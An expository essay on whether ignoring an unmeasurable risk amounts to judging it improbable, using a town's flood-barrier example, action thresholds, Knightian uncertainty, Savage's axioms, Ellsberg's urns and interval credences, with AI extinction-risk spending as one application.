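# Whether ignoring a risk amounts to judging it improbable

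## The objection and the three claims inside it

Some risks have no usable estimate because nobody has counted enough similar cases, the theory is weak or disputed, and the experts who do offer figures disagree widely. Decision-makers often say that it is too early to estimate such a risk, and carry on as before. A common objection is that they have already estimated it. On this view, anyone who leaves things as they are treats the risk as small, because someone who thought it small would act the same way. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of what people have reason to believe, and to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It also comes up in practice when officials have to act before the evidence is in.

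Climate policy is a well-documented case. In 2000 a special report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, set out 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The scenario team used six computer models and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios. Other contributors to the panel wanted probabilities in a later assessment. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), they argued that good decisions need well-defined probabilities, and that decision-makers who get none from the experts will make up their own, with politics mixed in. Nakicenovic was also the first-named author of the scenario report, so this account comes from one side. The best-known recent case is the dispute over AI, in which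 the economist Tyler Cowen called human extinction "a distant possibility" and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), asked what percentage he meant.

The reply applies only to people who change nothing. Someone can hold that a risk has no usable number and still call for precautions, and the emissions scenarios could have done both without contradiction.

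### Belief, behaviour and justification

The reply sounds like a single thought, but people use it to make three different claims.

The claim about belief is that anyone who ignores a risk believes it is improbable. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim their credence, and express it as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). On this reading, a person who does nothing about a risk has a low credence that the harm will happen. If they also say that nobody can estimate the risk, the claim implies that they are either mistaken about what they believe or pretending.

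The claim about behaviour is that anyone who ignores a risk acts as if its probability were below the action threshold, whatever they believe about it. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which protection is worth the money or effort it takes. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because the threshold is high when protection takes a lot of money or effort, and a probability below it need not be small.

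The claim about justification is that ignoring a risk is defensible only if there is reason to think its probability is below the action threshold. Someone who makes this claim is asking the other person for an argument and need not care what that person believes.

Suppose a tenant has an old gas boiler and no carbon monoxide alarm, and the thought of a leak has never crossed her mind. She behaves exactly as she would if she were sure the boiler was safe, so the claim about behaviour is true of her. But she has no belief about leaks, so the claim about belief is false. A friend might still tell her that she ought to have had some reason for going without an alarm, since alarms are cheap and carbon monoxide kills people in their sleep. If the friend is right, the claim about justification is also true of her, even though she has no belief about leaks.

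In another version of the story, she has thought about the risk and considers a leak improbable, but she still opens the bedroom window every night as a precaution. A visitor who noticed only that she has no alarm would say that she ignores the risk and acts as if it were negligible. This time she does hold the belief, but the visitor is wrong about her behaviour.

Or suppose she keeps the window shut and thinks a leak improbable, but can give no reason why. Her flat contains dozens of other hazards about which she knows just as little, and protecting herself against all of them would cost more than she earns. Perhaps she is justified in ignoring some of them without evidence that each one is rare. Anyone who accepts that defence rejects the claim about justification, although the claims about belief and behaviour are true of her. Whether to accept it is a hard question that we can't answer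 from facts about her beliefs or habits.

People who raise the objection rarely say which claim they mean. Alexander's version is mostly about justification. He writes that generating a belief takes "epistemic work", and he suspects that Cowen may have no particular percentage in mind. If so, the claim about belief is false of Cowen, and the remaining complaint is that he owes his readers a reason. The argument within the IPCC is closer to the claim about belief, but it is a prediction about third parties, namely that officials will form their own estimates if experts keep silent. That may be true of some officials and false of others, and only observation could settle it.

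### Risks that nobody can measure

The standard distinction here comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his account, people can measure a probability by calculating it from the set-up, as with a fair die, or by counting how often something has happened in a large class of similar cases, as a fire insurer does with houses. The insurer does not know which house will burn but knows roughly how many will, so the losses become a regular cost of doing business.

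A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has nothing of the kind. He can calculate some of the figures, but his final view is what Knight calls an estimate, and for estimates there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances" because the situation is too nearly unique. Knight also gives the example of an urn of black and red balls. A person who has counted the balls knows the probability of drawing a red one. Someone who has looked into the urn without counting has an estimate, and someone who knows only that it holds both colours is aware only of their own ignorance. Knight thought these differences were matters of degree, since almost every case can be compared with others to some extent.

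People who say that a risk has no number can appeal to Knight, but he supports them less than they might expect. He insists that "a judgment of probability is actually made in such cases". The manufacturer forms a view of how the extension will turn out, and usually a second view of how far to trust the first. He has no measurement that others could check, but he generally has a private judgment in the form of a fraction. This favours the claim about belief, at least for people who have considered a risk as carefully as a manufacturer considers a large investment. However, Knight presents this as an observation, without experimental evidence, and admits that the psychology is obscure.

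Knight also holds that in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person expresses the opinion as so many successes in so many trials and feels the same about it as about any other odds. But he adds that few decisions stand alone, because a person makes many judgments in a lifetime and the errors partly cancel out. The exception he allows is a decision on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. By his reasoning, then, the lack of a measured probability matters least to how people act when the risk is catastrophic.

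The British economist John Maynard Keynes took a starker view of what people know. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) described life expectancy and the weather as only slightly or moderately uncertain, and roulette as not uncertain at all in his sense. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the fate of private fortunes by 1970. For such matters, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." He then made the claim about behaviour, that because people have to act, they overlook this awkward fact and behave exactly as they would if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results.

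Keynes thought people manage this by following conventions. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, and so largely ignore changes whose character they know nothing about. They also assume that current prices reflect the future correctly, and they copy what most other people do. A person who follows these conventions can ignore a risk without ever judging how probable it is, and so may not believe it is improbable. Keynes did not think the conventions justified much. He described them as ways of saving face, resting on so flimsy a foundation that calm could turn into panic without warning.

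Knight and Keynes therefore disagree more about the state of mind of a person who has to act than about what can be measured. Knight thinks the person usually has an opinion and some degree of confidence in it, while Keynes thinks an investor may have only a habit. Both could be right about different people, in which case the claim about belief has to be checked case by case.

Policy analysts now more often speak of deep uncertainty, a wider idea than Knight's. Lempert and colleagues define it as a situation in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on one or more of the following:

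- the models that describe how the system works;
- the probabilities to feed into those models;
- the values by which to rank the possible results.

Under the words "cannot agree", ten officials may each have a precise credence and still face deep uncertainty together, because their numbers differ and nobody has the authority to choose among them. The definition also covers disagreements about values, which data about frequencies would not resolve. RAND, an American research institute, has done much of the work on the subject. The definition in its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* has the same three parts, with experts or stakeholders as the people who do not know or cannot agree.

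### The town and its barrier

A simple case separates the missing probability from these other difficulties. A town on a river can spend 10 million on a flood barrier. A flood would cost the town 1,000 million. The barrier would halve the chance of a flood but would not reduce the damage if one came. Nobody can say how likely a flood is, because the records are short and building work upstream has changed the river since they began.

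The case is simpler than any real one because only the probability of a flood is unknown. At most one flood comes during the life of the barrier. The engineers agree about the price, the damage and the halving, and the town could raise the money. In a real town, people would also disagree about the model of the river and about what a flooded old quarter is worth beyond the repair bill.

If the council never votes, no barrier goes up. This is the default, the outcome if nobody decides anything, and it depends on arrangements that people made earlier. A neighbouring town might have an old by-law that sends the money to the builders unless the council stops it. If that council does nothing, it gets a barrier. Its members may know exactly as little about the river as the first council does, but by the logic of the objection they are acting as if a flood were likely enough to be worth guarding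 against. The objection therefore implies that two equally ignorant councils acted on opposite assumptions, even though both did nothing.

### Four people who do nothing

Suppose that four members of the first council all let the matter lie.

One of them, a retired engineer, has walked the banks, read the records and concluded that a flood is very unlikely. All three claims fit him fairly well, because he has a low credence, acts on it and can say why he holds it, although his reasons may be poor. Even so, his credence may not be low enough to justify ignoring the risk, since a probability that people would ordinarily call very low can still lie above the action threshold when the possible loss is large enough.

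The lawyer has read the same records and thinks they support no conclusion. She has suspended judgment, meaning she has considered the question and deliberately taken no position. It would be wrong to say that she believes a flood improbable, and she will object, with some justification, that she does not believe it probable either. (Some philosophers would describe her state by an interval credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single number.) Yet the barrier is still unbuilt, so the claim about behaviour and the demand for a reason both still apply.

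A newcomer who joined the council last month has never thought about floods. She is unaware of the risk, so she has neither accepted nor rejected any claim about it, and it would be odd to ask for her reasons. She, or whoever briefed her, could at most be criticised for not looking into the risk.

The treasurer expects a flood. He does nothing because he distrusts the engineers and thinks the barrier useless, or because he believes the town would do more good by spending the 10 million on the hospital. The claim about belief is false of him. The claim about behaviour holds only in its strict form. In his view, either the probability of a flood would have to be very high to justify the barrier, or no probability would justify it, so a flood can be likely and still fall below the action threshold. The looser claim that he acts as if the risk were small is false.

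The council's minutes would look the same for all four, but new information would begin to reveal their differences. A convincing study that found a high chance of flooding should change the engineer's mind and give the lawyer a view. It might be the first the newcomer has heard of the matter. It would not change the treasurer's position, though a cheaper barrier, or one he trusted, might.

People's answers about a risk can also mislead. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online essay about the relative inaction of machine-learning researchers, cites a mid-2022 survey in which 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI. Judging by their answers, they resemble the treasurer, who sees a large risk but does little about it. The essay attributes much of the inaction to people not having thought much about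 the matter. One reader commented that most such researchers probably have no state of mind that a probability would describe well, whatever they write on a form, because extinction is not among the outcomes they seriously consider. The same reader contrasted them with the many people, epidemiologists included, who said in the early months of COVID-19 that evidence for masks was lacking and did not suggest wearing them anyway. Those people had considered the possibility, so critics could fault the way they decided. The comment rests on impressions of the field, and the survey cannot test it, because people like the lawyer and the newcomer would also write down a number if a form asked for one.

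## How a probability is read off from inaction

The claim about behaviour is the easiest of the three to defend, because checking it doesn't require knowing what anyone is thinking. Its defenders argue that a person who does nothing has still made a choice. They then work out which probabilities would make that choice the best one.

### Choices nobody can decline

The idea that some choices are unavoidable is much older than decision theory. In *Pensées*, Pascal imagines someone who thinks reason cannot settle whether God exists, blames believers and unbelievers alike for taking a side, and says the right course is not to wager at all. Pascal replies, "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional." He agrees that reason cannot decide the question, but he does not accept ignorance as an excuse for not wagering. He argues that if the possible gain is infinite and the stake finite, the wager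 is worth making at any finite odds.

But Pascal does not infer belief from conduct. His imagined opponent says he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal accepts this and advises him to begin by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said, and to expect belief to follow. Until it does, the man acts as if God exists without believing it.

William James called such choices "forced" options in *The Will to Believe* (1896), meaning that the alternatives cover every possibility, so a person cannot avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because a person can stay at home. The choice between calling a theory true and calling it false is not forced either, because a person can decline to judge it. The choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because anyone who does not accept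 the truth goes without it.

By this test, the town on the river faces a forced option about its barrier, because when a flood comes the town will either have one or not. But nobody has to form an opinion about the chance of a flood, and the lawyer on the council avoids forming one. James's distinction therefore supports the claim about behaviour but does not settle the claim about belief.

James himself went further. In a footnote he writes that "belief is measured by action", and he describes the religious sceptic as "actively playing his stake as much as the believer is". He compares the sceptic to a man who puts off proposing to a woman indefinitely because he is not perfectly sure she will prove an angel. The man loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. This is right about what he loses, but it doesn't follow that he thinks she is no angel. (It also matters whether he can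 still propose next year with more to go on, an option that many people who leave a risk alone believe they have.)

### From choices to a probability

Inferring a probability from a choice requires a theory of how the two are connected. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey supplied one in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential version in 1954. In both, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values to her of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

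Ramsey's method begins with an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin. If she does not mind whether she gets a holiday on heads and a dinner on tails or the other way round, and the same is true of any other pair of prizes, she must think heads and tails equally likely. An experimenter can then use gambles on the coin to measure how much she values other prizes, because a prize she likes exactly as much as an even chance of the best and worst prizes must be halfway between them in value. Next, the experimenter offers her a prize that she receives only if the river floods, and finds the smallest sure prize she would accept instead. If the sure prize is worth 3 on a scale where the flood prize is worth 100 and nothing is worth 0, her probability of a flood is 3%.

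Savage started from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. He proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. The most important axioms for present purposes are:

- completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C;
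- the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in the event of a flood, that result has no bearing on which of them she prefers;
- state-independence: she ranks prizes in the same order whether or not there is a flood.

Completeness matters most for reading a probability off inaction. An observer who sees no barrier concludes that the council prefers having no barrier, or at least does not prefer having one. But a council that has never managed to rank the two options also ends up without a barrier. Savage's completeness axiom rules this case out by assuming that the council ranks every pair of options anyone could describe, including gambles that nobody will ever offer. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that dropping completeness and state-independence from a similar set of axioms leaves a set of probabilities, each paired with its own scale of values, instead of a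 single probability.

Both methods also use far more evidence than inaction provides. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that the conditions on which a person would be willing to bet reveal her probability (quoted in Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). Finding those conditions takes many choices at different odds, but an observer of the town sees only one choice, at one price.

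### The action threshold

One choice is still enough to set a limit. Let *L* be the loss if the harm occurs and *p* its probability without protection. Protection costs *C* and removes a fraction *e* of that probability. The expected costs are:

- doing nothing: *pL*
- protecting: *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*

Doing nothing has the lower expected loss when *pL* is less than *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. Subtracting (1 − *e*)*pL* from both sides leaves *epL* < *C*, so inaction is best only when *p* is below the action threshold, *C*/(*eL*).

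In the flood example, the expected cost is 1,000*p* million if the council does nothing and (10 + 500*p*) million if it builds the barrier. The two are equal when *p* is 2%, so a council that leaves the barrier unbuilt acts as if the probability of a flood were below 2%. Any value from 0 up to 2% fits, because a council that thought a flood impossible and one that put the probability at 1.9% would both do nothing. To narrow the range, an observer would have to know the most the council would pay for the barrier. If that were 5 million, the implied probability would be 5/500, or 1%.

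This is a strong argument, and it holds even if the council never calculated anything. The short records do not weaken it, because they make *p* hard to know but do not change the price of the barrier, the damage or the probability at which the barrier becomes worth building. If losing 1,000 million would hurt the town twice as much as the figure suggests, because it could never recover, the threshold falls to 1% and the council's inaction is harder to defend. Anyone who agrees that the town should build if *p* is 5%, and that it should not build now, has accepted that *p* is below 5%, even if they insist that nobody can estimate it.

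How much an observer learns from the limit depends on the price and quality of the protection. The loss in this table is always 1,000 million.

| Cost of the barrier (millions) | Share of the flood risk it removes | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one half | 0.2% |
| 10 | nine tenths | 1.1% |
| 10 | one half | 2% |
| 100 | one half | 20% |
| 100 | one tenth | 100% |
| 10 | one two-hundredth | no probability is high enough |

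If the barrier cost 1 million, a council that did nothing would be acting as if the chance of a flood were below 1 in 500. A council that thought a flood unlikely, with a chance of 5%, would still build the barrier. The tenant without a carbon monoxide alarm is in the same position as the council that did nothing. If the barrier cost 100 million, a council that put the chance at 15% would do better not to build it, and few people would call a 15% chance of a ruinous flood small. In the last row, the council would be right not to build even if it were certain of a flood. People who tell others that they are acting as if a risk were small have usually assumed, without saying so, that a cheap and effective precaution exists.

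### Probability times stakes

We have to assume that a given sum of money is worth the same to a person whatever happens before enough of her choices would fix her probabilities exactly, as Savage's theorem seems to allow. Economists call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set it out in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni has written about it at length.

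Suppose a councillor is equally happy to receive 100 if the river floods or 100 if it stays dry. The usual inference is that he puts the chance of a flood at one half. But if money would be worth twice as much to him after a flood, because he would have a house to repair, then his indifference means that he puts the chance at one third. Both interpretations fit every bet he accepts or refuses. As Baccelli explains, this happens because expected utility multiplies each probability by a value. A theorist can raise the probability of a state and scale down the value of everything that happens in it to match, without changing how the options rank.

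Savage's condition that prizes keep their order in every state does not prevent this. The councillor prefers 200 to 100 both in a flood and in a dry year, even if the extra 100 matters twice as much to him in a flood. Karni concludes that the unique probability in Savage's theorem rests on a convention about values that no choice could confirm or refute. Baccelli agrees within expected utility theory, where any probabilities will fit a person's choices, provided that none is zero for an event she treats as possible.

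The town would pay for the barrier out of this year's budget, while any flood damage would come later. One councillor puts the chance of a flood at 1% and counts a million lost then as equal to a million spent now. Another puts the chance at 4% but counts a million lost then as a quarter of a million now, perhaps because he expects most residents to have moved away. Both would pay up to 5 million for the barrier, so they would make the same decision at any price, although one thinks a flood four times as likely as the other does. Inferring a probability from a decision is even harder for catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe changes what money can do. A person who was sure that humanity was about to die out would have no reason to accept a bet that paid her afterwards.

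Jacques Drèze, who worked on the question from 1961, and later economists have shown that a person's choices can sometimes reveal her probabilities if she can influence the event herself. Baccelli argues that she doesn't need this influence if she follows certain rules other than expected utility. Both results require further assumptions about her values and a large, varied set of choices, so a single refusal to build a barrier is far too little evidence. A simpler remedy, except for theorists who want to rely on behaviour alone, is to ask the councillors what they think and count their answers as evidence.

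### Other reasons to do nothing

Even when money has a constant value, a decision-maker may stand to lose a different amount from the one an observer has in mind. If the national government would pay for four fifths of the repairs, the town would lose only 200 million, and its threshold would rise from 2% to 10%.

Or suppose that the 1,000 million of damage would fall equally on five towns, any one of which could build the barrier for all of them. All five put the chance of a flood at 5%. The barrier would then save them an average of 25 million in total, well above its cost of 10 million, but only 5 million each, so no town builds it alone. An observer who applied the 2% threshold would wrongly conclude that all five thought a flood improbable. At 15% the barrier would save each town 15 million, more than its whole cost, but each might still hold back in the hope that a neighbour would pay.

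James describes a similar case with braver people. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else backs him up. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, he says, nobody would try to rob trains. An observer can learn from the passengers' inaction what they expect of each other, but not how dangerous they think the robbers are.

Short horizons have the same effect. Suppose a flood is equally likely in any year of the barrier's forty-year life, and the mayor cares only about damage during her own four-year term. She counts only a tenth of the risk, so her threshold is 20%. If she also counts only the fifth of the damage that the town would have to pay for, her threshold is 100%, and she would have no reason to build even if she were certain of a flood. Doubts about the engineers also raise the threshold. A council that thinks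 the barrier has only a one-in-ten chance of working as designed should use 5% for *e* instead of 50%, which again gives a threshold of 20%.

A defender of the claim about behaviour can answer that all of this belongs in the formula. If *C*, *e* and *L* are the figures as the decision-maker sees them, then anyone who chooses by expected cost and does nothing does act as if *p* were below the resulting threshold. This is correct, but it makes the claim much less useful, because an observer has to know a good deal about the person's aims and opinions to calculate that threshold. Public figures for cost and damage also give a definite number, but it may have nothing to do with the people concerned.

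### Spending on existential risk from AI

The economist Charles Jones does this calculation for a whole society in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of about 10 million dollars that US government agencies place on an American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than the country's annual income per head of about 85,000 dollars. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

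In his model a single representative person divides income between consumption and protection, and a one-time risk of extinction comes due at the end of a period of years. The main case uses these figures:

- a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, against median answers of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers that he cites;
- half of that risk removable in principle;
- half of the removable part eliminated by spending one full year's income on it;
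- ten years in which to spend;
- no value placed on future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around these values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given sum would remove.

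Jones asks how much to spend, whereas the town can only accept or refuse a barrier, but his model also contains an action threshold. Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the value of removing all the removable risk by the effectiveness of spending over the whole period. Spending nothing is best only if the product is below 1. In his main case, the two values are 0.6 of a year's income and 5, so the product is 3. With everything else unchanged, the product falls to 1 when the risk is about a third of 1%, which is therefore the threshold. If spending were a fifth as effective, the threshold would be about 1.7%. If, in addition, only a fifth as much of the risk were removable, it would be about 8%, which is higher than one of the two survey medians.

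A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, compared a spending figure with Jones's result and found that it was 0.03% of what he said could be justified. Very low spending is consistent with a tiny risk, but also with a risk of several per cent that money can do little about, so the model can't be used to infer from such a gap that society thinks the risk is tiny. The model also assumes that one person decides for everyone and enjoys the whole benefit, which isn't true of any government or company. Jones notes that the actions of AI companies have huge effects on other people, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. Like the five towns, these companies could all take the risk seriously and still spend too little.

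Jones's comparison with COVID-19 shows how far off a backward calculation can be. Reduced activity cost the United States nearly 4% of national income, but his earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had estimated that avoiding the pandemic was worth 28%, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. Working backwards from the 4% by simple proportion would suggest that Americans expected a death rate of about 0.06%. That conclusion would be wrong because reducing activity gave only partial protection, and Jones sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

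### Whether an implied probability is a state of mind

Solving all these difficulties would let an observer extract a single probability from the council's choices. But several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda (2000), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), have objected that a probability can make sense of someone's choices without being anything in that person's mind.

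Quantities other than probability would explain the choices equally well. Suppose a councillor keeps a "worry score" equal to the square of the probability, and has learned to build defences when the score passes 0.0004. That is the square of 0.02, so she builds in exactly the cases where someone with a 2% threshold would. With suitable rules for combining scores, the match could extend to all her choices. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she has a credence, has a score, or has neither and follows a habit that happens to give the same answers.

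The implied probability may also be one that nobody holds. When the council does nothing, the standard figures imply a probability below 2%, but the treasurer expects a flood and the lawyer has no view. In the neighbouring town with the by-law, the implied probability is above 2% even if nobody alive has thought about the river. People can also hold credences that none of their choices reveal. A hydrologist in another country may be confident that the town will flood but have no vote and nothing at stake.

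In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), written three years after his original essay, Ramsey gave up the earlier essay's psychological reading of probability. He instead treated probability as a condition of consistency within the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, an implied probability is a way to check whether someone's choices are consistent.

A resident could apply such a check to the council. Suppose the council has paid 10 million to halve the chance of a dam failure that would also cost 1,000 million. It is then acting as if a dam failure were at least 2% likely and a flood at most 2% likely. If the evidence about both is equally thin, the resident can fairly ask the council to explain the difference, without claiming to know what any of its members believe. The council may have a good answer, such as that the dam's insurers required the work.

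## When judgment is withheld: suspended judgment and interval credences

The lawyer on the town council has suspended judgment and declines to put a number on the chance of a flood. If she does nothing, the standard figures imply a probability below 2%, but only if she chooses as if she had a single probability. People who have thought hard about a risk don't always choose that way.

### Ellsberg's urns

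The best-known evidence comes from questions about coloured balls. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) describes situations where many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices that no assignment of probabilities can fit.

Two urns each contain 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. The player knows nothing about the mixture in Urn I, which may hold anything from no red balls to 100. She wins $100 if a ball drawn at random has the colour she bet on, and nothing if it doesn't. Ellsberg asked people which bet they preferred, or whether they were indifferent, in each of these pairs:

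- red from Urn I or black from Urn I;
- red from Urn II or black from Urn II;
- red from Urn I or red from Urn II;
- black from Urn I or black from Urn II.

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But most would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the bet is on red or on black. Let *r* be the player's probability of drawing red from Urn I. If she prefers Urn II for red, *r* must be less than one half. If she prefers Urn II for black, 1 − *r* must be less than one half, so *r* must be more than one half. No value of *r* meets both conditions, and none fits the choices of the small minority who prefer Urn I for both colours.

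An observer who saw only the choice about red would conclude that the player thinks Urn I holds fewer red balls than black, and one who saw only the choice about black would conclude the opposite. A council's failure to build a barrier is also a single choice, and an observer can nearly always find some probability that fits a single choice, whether or not the chooser had assigned one.

Ellsberg also warns against inferring from someone's indifference between two bets that she thinks them equally likely to win. Someone who doesn't mind whether she bets on red or black from Urn I may think the colours equally likely, or she may look only at the worst result of each bet, which is the same for both.

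Ellsberg got these answers by putting hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than in a laboratory, because he wanted to know what people would choose after reflection. Some changed their answers when they saw the conflict with Savage's axioms, but others, including Savage himself, kept to their choices. An almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman supported the finding. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, thought the choices were mistaken and that people who made them needed more practice with the axioms. But even if he was right about how people ought to choose, an observer could not infer a probability from the choices they made.

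### A range instead of a number

A range of probabilities might describe the player's opinion of Urn I even if no single number does. In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley explained such ranges by the prices at which a person would trade. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the town floods and nothing otherwise. The lower end of the lawyer's interval credence is the most she would pay for the ticket, as a percentage of 100. The upper end is the least she would accept for selling one, knowing she would owe the buyer 100 after a flood. If she would pay up to 0.10 and would not sell for less than 30, her interval runs from 0.1% to 30%. At any price in between, she may decline both to buy and to sell. A person with a single probability has one price, below which she buys and above which she sells.

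Walley thought the main reason for having a range was lack of information. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A passer-by deciding how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste has no statistics on such bags, and 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%, so a range such as 10% to 80% is tempting. Ignorance does not always make a range attractive. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a credence close to 50% is clearly right, because nothing favours even over odd.

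Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and being told 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton thinks that anyone who agrees has already accepted some imprecision and can only argue about how much. A defender of single numbers can reply that the friend's mistake was to claim to know her own credence to eight digits, since she might have an exact credence without being able to know it that precisely.

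An interval credence differs from a margin of error. A surveyor who gives the height of a riverbank to within ten centimetres assumes that it has an exact height. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, denies that a person with an interval credence has an exact credence somewhere inside it, or that she is predicting the credence she would reach after more thought. He concedes that the ends of the interval are partly arbitrary, since the lawyer could hardly explain why hers starts at 0.1% and not 0.2%. He still thinks two rough limits are less arbitrary than one exact figure.

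### What a refusal reveals about a range

A person with an interval credence can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value, because different probabilities in the interval may favour different options. The most common proposal is a rule called maximality, under which she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in her interval. She may then choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another to it.

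On the town's figures, the expected net gain from building the barrier is (500*p* − 10) million. Across the lawyer's range for *p*, this runs from a loss of 9.5 million to a gain of 140 million. Maximality therefore allows her to vote either way, though other ranges can give different results.

| Range for the probability of a flood | Net gain from building (millions) | What maximality allows |
|---|---|---|
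| 0.1% to 1% | −9.5 to −5 | only leaving the barrier unbuilt |
| 0.1% to 30% | −9.5 to +140 | either |
| 1.9% to 90% | −0.5 to +440 | either |
| 3% to 30% | +5 to +140 | only building |

If an observer knows that a councillor follows this rule, he can infer from her refusal to build that the lower end of her range is not above 2%, since otherwise every probability in the range would favour building. He can infer nothing about the upper end, which could be 1% or 90%. By the same reasoning, he could infer from a vote to build only that the upper end is not below 2%.

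The claim about behaviour has to be weakened for such a person. She acts as if the probability of a flood might be below 2%, not as if it is. A critic who tells her that she is treating the risk as small has learned something about the lowest probability she takes seriously, but is assuming that she rules out probabilities of 2% or more.

When maximality allows both options, it does not tell the lawyer which to choose. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley suggested the rule that, in such cases, a person keeps to the status quo unless some alternative is better under every probability in her set. This would explain the two councils that both did nothing, though an old by-law gave one town a barrier. Both councils could hold the same opinion about the river, with a probability range of 0.1% to 30%, and neither would see enough reason to depart from what will happen anyway.

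But explaining why people leave things alone does not justify doing so. The by-law may date from a council that knew no more about the river than this one, and it is hard to see why its vote should settle the matter now. The cost of changing course is a better reason, but the price of the barrier should already include it. Without Bewley's rule, a wide range gives the lawyer no more reason to leave the barrier unbuilt than to build it, so a council that widened its range to excuse inaction would have an equally good excuse to spend the money.

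### Neither building nor scrapping

One way to test whether someone has a single credence is to reverse the starting point. Suppose the barrier already exists, and the town could scrap it and recover the 10 million. Scrapping it would double the chance of a flood, back to *p*. The lawyer would not spend 10 million to build the barrier, but she says she would not scrap it to recover 10 million either.

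If she has a single credence and chooses by expected cost, refusing to build means her credence is at most 2%, and refusing to scrap means it is at least 2%. Only a credence of exactly 2% fits both refusals. But if she would still refuse to build for 9 million and still refuse to scrap for 11 million, her credence would have to be both at most 1.8% and at least 2.2%, so no single credence explains both choices.

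Her range explains them easily. Building is better on every probability in the range only if the barrier costs less than 0.5 million, and scrapping is better on every probability only if the town recovers more than 150 million. Between those prices, she follows Bewley's rule by leaving things as they are. DiGiovanni treats this insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of interval credences. Someone exactly balanced between two options should switch as soon as one of them gets slightly better, but the lawyer does not. In DiGiovanni's example, a person who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm learns that an open letter in favour has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. This is some evidence for the pause, but he thinks it may leave the person as undecided as before.

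However, two refusals do not prove that she has a range. People often value what they already have more than an identical thing they could buy, and a councillor may fear being blamed for demolishing a barrier more than for never building one. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test to detect bias towards the status quo. They argued that someone who resists change in both directions should explain why the present position is the best one. The lawyer could answer that she doesn't think it is the best and merely can't rank the alternatives. To check this, the observer would have to ask how she arrived at her prices.

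### Elga's two bets

Refusing both to remove protection and to add it can also be expensive. Suppose a county is responsible for two identical towns on the same river, only one of which has a barrier. If the county received 11 million for scrapping that barrier and spent 9 million building one in the other town, it would gain 2 million and leave the expected damage unchanged, whatever the chance of a flood. If it considers the two proposals separately and refuses both, it forgoes the 2 million without reducing the expected damage.

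Elga builds his argument for single probabilities on a simpler case. Let *H* be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A person is offered two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and will not change her mind about *H* in between. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever happens. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would therefore not refuse both.

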